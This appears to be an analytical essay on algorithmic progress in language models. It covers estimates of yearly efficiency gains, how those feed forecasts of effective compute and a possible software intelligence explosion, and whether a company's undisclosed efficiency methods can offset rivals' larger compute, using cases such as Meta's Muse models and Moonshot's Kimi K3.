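A lower loss after the first stage of training may not mean a better finished model either. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower task. They found that once the first stage had used enough data, models first trained with AdamW did better than those first trained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with fewer training tokens per parameter.

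### Who can find gains that depend on scale

If a method's advantage grows with compute, a company with little compute might never notice it. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. It would match the old method at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP and be 8.5 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at 10^18 FLOP would reject it. Testing at several smaller budgets would reveal the trend, but the MIT extrapolation shows how much a small error in the slope can change the prediction.

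Even so, many important methods took little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. About half would still have been possible if total compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, and about half if computing power had been capped at that of eight H100s.

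The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the experiments that tested its parts, on a machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips. A *nanochat* run now uses about the same compute. So the transformer's gain, which grew most with scale in the MIT study, was already visible in experiments a small team could afford.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute. Many of these do the same mathematical operations more efficiently, so researchers didn't have to train a large model to check that the loss would stay the same. But researchers sometimes needed many chips. The development of ZeRO, a method for dividing the data structures used in training a model among chips, used hardware with about as much computing power as 50 H100s.

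Among innovations that took substantial training compute to discover, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2028, a typical one would need about 10^24 FLOP, more than was used to train Chinchilla. Most universities and small companies would be unable to run experiments of that size.

Barnett also counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced successful methods, leaving out failed attempts, later tests in larger models and the private work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures therefore show that inventing a method has often taken little compute, but they omit much of the compute needed to find out which methods work at scale. A large company has an advantage here because it can test a promising idea at several intermediate sizes before using it in a full training run.

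More compute can also make a good idea easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if the transformer were invented today, even a badly programmed version would clearly beat an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage is so large at current levels of compute. The advantage is much smaller at 10^15 FLOP, and poor settings could have hidden much of it.

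## How large is the yearly gain, and what do forecasts do with it?

Experiments on small models show how much individual changes help, but forecasters usually want one figure for how much all improvements together reduce the compute needed from one year to the next. They mostly get it from records of past models. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of 60.

### Two ways to read the record

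In the simpler method, researchers choose a fixed level of performance, find the least compute that any model has needed to reach it at each date, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It makes few assumptions, but each line depends on only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that compute needs fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

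The other method fits a scaling law to all the models at once and adds a time trend. Ho and colleagues used this form:

L = E + A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute from better methods grows at the rate a + b. This approach uses every model and averages over all levels of performance. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), its drawbacks are that it needs a lot of data and that the assumed formula is unlikely to be exactly right.

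### Halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then tested how well about 90 versions of the formula predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which forecasters usually round to 3.

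As a check, they tracked the least compute needed to match three older models. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The estimated speed of progress therefore varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model.

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, the growth in actual compute accounts for nearly 60% of the combined gain. In a second calculation, they averaged over different ways of dividing the credit and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better methods. This is good historical evidence that compute contributed more than better methods, though it doesn't cover models released since 2023.

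The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, since no two models in the data show a gain of even 10,000. Some of the gain came from letting models read more text before each prediction. By a rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from this change was 10–60% as large as the drop from all the progress the study measured. The method also can't separate gains due to better text from gains due to better use of the same text.

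The uncertainty has grown since publication. The original confidence interval corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year. Epoch AI reports that recalculating with updated data gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, although the central estimate is still 3.

### More from each parameter or more from each token?

For a model of fixed size, the split between a and b matters more than their sum, because only growth in effective parameters lowers the loss plateau.

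Ho and colleagues' central estimates imply that a is about 0.06 and b is 0.90, which would mean that effective parameters grew by 6% a year and effective data by a factor of 2.5. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, a 6% gain in effective parameters lowers the plateau of a 70-billion-parameter model by less than 0.002. If the whole yearly gain had gone into parameters instead, the plateau would have fallen by about 0.023 in the first year.

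The data can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own. When the team repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, high estimates of one came with low or negative estimates of the other, and only the combined gain in compute was fairly stable. Ho later added that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. The two effects are probably hard to separate because developers have tended to increase model size and data together.

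The preferred formula also leaves out the irreducible loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate it, so it can't show how close models are to that limit. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones. The densing law's 11-fold yearly growth doesn't settle the question either, because it comes from benchmark scores.

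### What if some labs have better methods?

The time trend assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which rules out undisclosed advantages. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction.

If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit includes only the amount of data and attributes the whole gain to it. This overestimates the value of data and leaves less improvement for the time trend to explain, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. But a lab with better methods might instead use less data, because it can beat its rivals without more. The fit would then underestimate the value of data and overestimate the rate of progress.

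Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a lab's methods and the amount of data it used was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the simulated labs differed, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate of 2.7 times a year is too high. In experiments that kept methods fixed, the data exponent β was about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress in data efficiency is the time trend divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Applying this correction to the whole estimate would reduce it to about 1.12 times a year.

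Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. As one possible reason, Ho and colleagues note that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and that their curve and the experimental one have similar slopes over much of that range. Even so, Ho has called the objection potentially devastating.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which model gets which method. Experiments also tend to give lower rates. Patel and Han measured a yearly gain of 1.57 times for newer text and newer model recipes together, and the MIT ablations imply a yearly gain of about 2.2 times at large budgets. But both studies rely on small models and leave out post-training, so they don't rule out faster progress in the models that companies sell.

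### Why later estimates are higher

Epoch AI lists several newer estimates. Two come from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and others, 2025). Another comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, who studied models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
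| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Statistical model | 6 | 2–50 |
| The same paper | Least compute | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher, December 2025 | Least compute | 16 or 60 | See below |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The first three ranges are 95% confidence intervals, 2–400 is the spread of individual results, and Ho's 2–50 is the range he considers 80% likely.

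Scher fitted a separate line for each score level on a combined set of benchmarks. The median line gave a gain of 16 times a year, and a weighted average gave 60. The average is higher partly because one level implied a gain of about 30,000 times a year. Scher's best guess for the following year was a gain of 20 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly later developers cut the compute needed to match an existing capability. Progress at the frontier is how much better the best possible model becomes for the same compute. If the first model to reach a level was trained inefficiently, the next one can appear to show rapid progress just by avoiding that waste. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are often suspected of being inefficient in this way, but leaving them out lowered Scher's average only from about 60 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

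Distillation also speeds up catch-up. But Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation doesn't make a better model possible at that budget. So a leading lab can't multiply its own compute by the catch-up rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to exclude distilled models from its main estimate, but developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

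Post-training also explains some of the increase, because the newer estimates include part of it and the 2024 estimate left it out. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as large as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. An earlier estimate put the gain at roughly 10 times on science and mathematics tests. But reasoning models use more compute for each answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used to run the model. Companies publish very little about how much compute post-training takes.

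Finally, newer models may have had more practice at the kinds of questions in the tests. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly for this, which seems too little. One of his examples is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scores far higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute, implying a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal practice removed newer models' apparent advantage on MMLU.

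Ho's guess of 10 covers all of training, including post-training and better data. It is a reasonable summary of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score has fallen, but a poor estimate of how quickly architectures and optimizers improve or how quickly the plateau falls.

### Multiplying the rate by compute growth

Forecasters combine the yearly gain with the growth in hardware to predict effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, which multiply to 3.75 times a year. Including better algorithms brings the total to about 10 times a year, which the paper calls conservative.

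That total leaves a factor of about 2.7 a year for algorithms, the same as the historical estimate. The paper also cites the newer estimate of 6, which would raise the total from 10 to more than 22 times a year. After three years, effective compute would grow 1,000 times at the lower rate and more than 11,000 times at the higher one.

Catch-up rates are more useful for forecasting how long limits based on training compute will remain effective. Some proposals would have governments monitor training runs above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better methods will let developers train dangerous models below any such threshold, and uses catch-up rates of 3 to 60 times a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, in two years it would take about 10^24 FLOP at the low rate, but only 3 × 10^21 at the high one. A regulator could plausibly monitor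 every run of 10^24 FLOP, but many small organisations could carry out a run of 3 × 10^21.

These calculations treat better methods and more compute as separate causes, but they aren't separate if a method's advantage grows with compute. In that case, a forecast can still be about right while compute keeps growing at its usual pace, because the two causes continue to combine as they did before. The forecast will be too high if compute growth slows.

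Forecasters usually multiply training compute by the quality of the methods to get capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better methods help only until their quality equals the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute also rises to 1,000, capability reaches a million. Past data in which methods and compute grew together could look much the same under either formula. But if compute were fixed, better methods would keep raising capability under the usual formula and would eventually stop raising it under the other.

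### Could automated research speed itself up without more chips?

The yearly rate is also central to a dispute about AI systems that do AI research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which could produce still better software. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the possibility that this loop keeps accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers.

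Economists often summarise the question with a number called the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If it is above 1, each doubling of research improves efficiency by more than enough to produce the next doubling, so progress accelerates, while below 1 it slows down. Researchers estimate the number by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a log scale.

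Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives returns of 1. Ho's guess of 10 times a year would raise the returns to 2.1, while Whitfill's ninefold correction would lower them to about 0.1. The yearly rate is therefore uncertain enough to change the answer.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Sustained acceleration requires AI both to become cheaper to run at a given task and to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Running costs matter here because they determine how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can support. Tadepalli combined four estimates of yearly efficiency gains:

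- 3.2 times from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on difficult science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware
- 2.7 times from Ho and colleagues
- 2.5 times from image recognition
- 1.09 times from the part of the MIT gain that doesn't depend on scale

The combined rate of efficiency gain is 2.5 times a year. Since research staff grew about 2.4 times a year, the returns are 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

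The figure of 1.09 is probably too low for this purpose. It excludes the transformer because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but a team with a fixed, reasonably large budget would still have gained a lot by adopting it. Forethought reported a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, or 1.9 times a year. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, that gives returns of about 0.7. But nearly all of that gain came from one invention, so it isn't good evidence of a steady rate.

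Cunningham and colleagues also tested the condition against evidence from current AI systems. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, below the 15% required, and the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.

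This suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger. But the 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows tenfold each year instead and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% is enough.

The strongest objection to an explosion is that much of the past gain may have depended on growth in training compute, whereas compute would stay fixed during an explosion. Forethought thinks acceleration is likely but accepts that this could block it. If methods improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the returns to research would also halve. Ho thinks this bottleneck is likely to be strong, and puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a single year at around 15%.

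Ho also describes ways around the bottleneck. AI agents might find a method that gives a very large gain at existing budgets, find many small improvements that don't depend on scale, or build better data, such as new practice environments. Ho suspects that the first two are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found such methods already. That reasoning is reasonable for large single gains but weaker for small ones, because AI agents can run far more experiments than people have had time for.

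Adding researchers won't necessarily speed up progress, because they also need chips for their experiments. Better judgement about which experiments to run would reduce that need. *TasteVal* (2026) compared how efficiently AI models and human experts used compute in research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 relative to the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4 had scored 0.03. But AI models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, while the best human participants first measured how much results varied between starting points and ignored any gains smaller than that. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI has suggested that progress could also be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results.

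Forethought also considered whether a shortage of data would stop the acceleration. Today's models learned current techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, which wouldn't exist for techniques that AI had just invented. AI systems would have to write this material themselves, so each step of progress would take longer. But if the delay is similar at every step, each step can still be faster than the one before. This argument works only if the effort of making new training material doesn't keep rising as the techniques become more advanced.

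## Does an undisclosed efficiency lead beat a compute lead?

Better methods, whether people or AI agents find them, keep a company ahead only until its rivals copy them or make up the difference with more chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines whether better methods or more chips matter more, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

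They compared each model's training compute, C, with its score, y, on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and fitted this formula:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to it, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect is the improvement that all developers shared. The developer effect is one company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the remainder is specific to a single model.

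Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The last period's effect is 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times as much compute. The same conversion gives each company's efficiency relative to small developers. The ranges in the table are rough 95% intervals based on the study's standard errors, treating 0.79 as exact.

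| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37–99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

This is good evidence that some companies get much higher scores from the same compute. But we can learn almost nothing from it about OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because the data include few of their models, and the compute those models used is uncertain.

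Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer about 18% and shared progress about 3%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Among models from the ten major developers, compute explained 45% and the developer 14%, though the developer's share was as high as 34% when the researchers split these models into a larger and a smaller half. Among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

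### Efficiency matters more below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues then examined what had changed between the best models of the first and last periods, and did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score 15%. The table gives each contribution in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
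| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

At the frontier, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, enough on its own to raise the score more than it actually rose. The researchers calculate that compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

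For the small models, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and private and shared improvements contributed about equally. When small developers are included, compute fell about 8,000-fold. Part of the saving is only apparent, because the figure for Nvidia's Minitron leaves out the compute that trained the larger model it was made from. Nvidia cut down that model and used distillation to restore its abilities.

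The frontier result explains why the best model of 2025 was better than the best of 2023, but every leading company's compute grew over those years. That growth can't explain which of two companies with similar compute is ahead, and a twofold difference in efficiency could easily put one in front. The researchers' conclusion is much stronger for a company whose compute falls far behind.

### Problems with the compute estimates

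The study calculates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture of experts, N should count only the active parameters, but the researchers seem to have used the total for DeepSeek-V3. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the study's figure. The active count gives 3.3 × 10^24, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24. DeepSeek therefore looks much less efficient in the study than it was.

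The error also weakens an important check. Parameter and token counts for the large closed models came from a website's estimates, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those models. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute still made the largest contribution, at +1.5. With the lower compute figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress.

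The estimate for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, may be too high as well. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later. If it were ten times too high, compute's contribution to the 2.5 rise in log-odds would be 2.1 instead of 2.9. The result also depends on the slope. Among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47. With that slope and the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, compute would contribute about 1.3, or half the rise. It would still be the largest single contribution, but a share of 80–90% looks too high.

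The developer effect doesn't separate methods from data either, because it includes private datasets, teacher models and fine-tuning. A company whose data happens to suit MMLU-Pro gets the same credit as one with a better architecture. The results also vary with the test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was equivalent to 11 times as much compute, and there was a 186-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company.

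Finally, the data end just as frontier models were changing. The researchers left out ten reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute those models used to answer questions. When they included them, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

### Thirty small gains against five times the compute

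Suppose a company has thirty improvements that no rival knows about, each equivalent to 3% more compute. If they combined perfectly, the gains would multiply to 1.03^30 = 2.43. If the company realises two thirds of that on a log scale, as in the MIT experiments on combined gains, it gets a factor of 1.8. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so this lead is equivalent to five months of growth.

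By the formula above, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain raises a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to 55%. That would beat a rival with equal compute, but a rival with five times as much compute would reach 63%. The first company would need about 80 of the small improvements to match that rival, and about 117 to offset a tenfold compute lead.

The comparison changes if both companies have to build a model of the same size. Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, as in current practice. The scaling law from the first section gives these falls in loss:

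| Advantage | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times the effective parameters | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1.8 times the effective data | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Five times the compute, same size | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Five times the compute, model 2.2 times as large | 0.029 | 0.023 |

At a fixed model size, thirty improvements that make each parameter more useful are worth about five times the compute, or more. Extra compute does little here because the model is already close to its plateau. To use that compute, a rival would also need 700 trillion tokens, nearly three times as much text as the Common Crawl archive holds. But the rival wins if the thirty improvements only make better use of data, or if it can build a larger model. It could also use its spare compute on looping or on a better teacher model. So many small techniques could plausibly produce the best model of its size, but this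 depends on their making each parameter more useful, and developers' lists of compute multipliers don't distinguish those gains from better use of data.

### Large training runs that lost

Epoch AI's estimates include some cases in which much more compute did not produce a model with a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
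|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute (Epoch AI has also put the ratio at a fifth). Kimi K2 Thinking scored within about two points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its compute, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch AI describes the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for either GPT-5 or Kimi K2 Thinking to have used more compute than Grok 4.

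Efficiency can therefore beat a fivefold compute lead in the final training run. The differences are too large for thirty gains of 3% to explain, and better post-training, data and distillation probably contributed more. The table also doesn't show that compute was unimportant to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, not final runs. A company with many chips can use them to find a way to train its next model with less compute.

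### How long a secret lasts

In that essay, Anson Ho considers whether a company can compete using a tenth of its rivals' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A small company might invent better methods, copy other people's, or train on the outputs of stronger models.

Ho doubts that companies with little compute invent faster. Such companies have good reasons to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has found several important ones. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes chips, and richer companies can pay researchers more. An early-career researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

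The largest American companies can use the architectures that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, but they publish much less themselves. Meta did not disclose the parameter count, architecture or training methods of its 2026 model Muse Spark, according to *Life After Llama*. Globaia describes how Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its AI-assisted research that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publication could accelerate other developers, so it evidently thinks that it still has methods worth copying.

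*High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes American companies hiring staff from rivals because those employees might know how a particular capability works. It calls this way of spreading knowledge slow and expensive. A new employee may also remember a few important ideas but not hundreds of settings, so a long list of small improvements should be harder to take to a rival than one large idea.

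Rivals can also rediscover a method once they know it works. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, knowing only the broad design. Its version scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, but may have used only about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic built one in about two weeks.

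A company that learns about a method still needs time to produce a model that uses it. It has to work out the details first, and then a new training run might take three months, in Ho's example. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they can't just copy finished recipes.

A company's lead depends on how quickly it finds improvements and how long each stays private. If a typical improvement stays private for six months, a company needs to find 60 a year to have 30 private ones at any time. If it stays private for only three months, the company needs to find 120 a year.

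Leads at the frontier have become short. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After February 2024, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Even o1, the first reasoning model, led for just over three months. A company can keep its secrets and still lose first place if a rival has different secrets or more compute.

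### What distillation can copy

Ho thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs is the best way for a small company to catch up, and that it can make training several times as efficient. It took only about 4 billion tokens to pass on many of the abilities of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to smaller Qwen models. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude.

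Smaller models distilled from R1 copy it less well. On GPQA, a science test, R1 scored 71.5%, while the distilled models scored 62.1% at 32 billion parameters, 49.1% at 7 billion and 33.8% at 1.5 billion. How much distillation seems to have copied also depends heavily on the test. The smallest model scored 83.9% on MATH, an easier test for these models, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 28.9% on AIME, a harder mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1.

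A company can also keep its best model private or block suspicious users, and good reasoning models still need their own trial-and-error training. Ho concludes that a developer probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though he calls the evidence limited and doesn't rule it out. His conclusion is reasonable for companies' total compute, but Kimi K2 Thinking shows that it doesn't apply to single training runs, where developers have nearly made up for much larger disadvantages.

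### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long the leaders' combined advantages last. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones on its index. In May 2026, it put the gap since January at four months, or 8 points. Chinese models, many of them open, had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

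Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026, and of six to seven months in cyber capabilities that October. Across the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open developers may therefore have prepared more for the public tests, and four months is probably too low an estimate of the general gap.

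If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. A four-month lag then equals a 2.2-fold difference in effective compute, and a seven-month lag equals a 4-fold difference. If methods improve tenfold a year, as in Ho's faster estimate, the differences are 3.4-fold and 8.7-fold. All of these are smaller than the 16-fold difference in training compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so Chinese developers seem to have made up part of their disadvantage through their own methods, copying and distillation. How much they made up depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress in methods.

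Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation and to loopholes in American export controls, and argues that Chinese companies lag because they have limited compute. It has a commercial interest in stricter controls, but the events of 2026 partly support its argument.

### Meta's recovery

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark after nine months of rebuilding its methods for the first stage of training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the new methods reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta measured this by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models.

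If each 3% improvement delivered two thirds of its log gain, it would take about 117 of them to reach a factor of ten. A few larger changes probably produced much of Meta's tenfold gain, and better data was one of them, since Meta credits architecture, optimisation and data together. Meta measured the gain against its own older model, so it isn't a measure of Meta's lead over its rivals. Meta also says Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but gives no figure.

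Six months later, Meta released Muse Wonder and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, which it trained at a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined set of tests, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that catching up had taken both a lot of compute and rigorous scientific work, as Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* reports. Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. Llama 4 shows that money alone had not been enough, but Meta's recovery can't show how far better methods would have taken a company without that budget.

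### Moonshot and the loss of chips

Moonshot is closer to a test of whether efficiency can make up for a lack of compute. In July 2026, with roughly 300 employees, it released Kimi K3, which early assessments placed level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who thought Moonshot's talent and its research on architecture, data and reinforcement learning made up for much of its lack of compute. A researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind thought distillation alone couldn't explain the results.

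However, K3 is a large model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot also stopped taking new subscriptions two days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026).

Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denies that they came from distillation. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that a person familiar with the company said in November that American safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If this account is right, architecture was only part of Moonshot's success.

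Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad. A new American rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies. According to the same article, Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely, because the capacity available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. A six-month delay would outweigh the five-month lead from thirty private improvements.

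Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation, which trains a model on rivals' outputs, slows post-training and therefore the updates between major models. Limits on compute mainly affect the large first stage of training that a new flagship needs.

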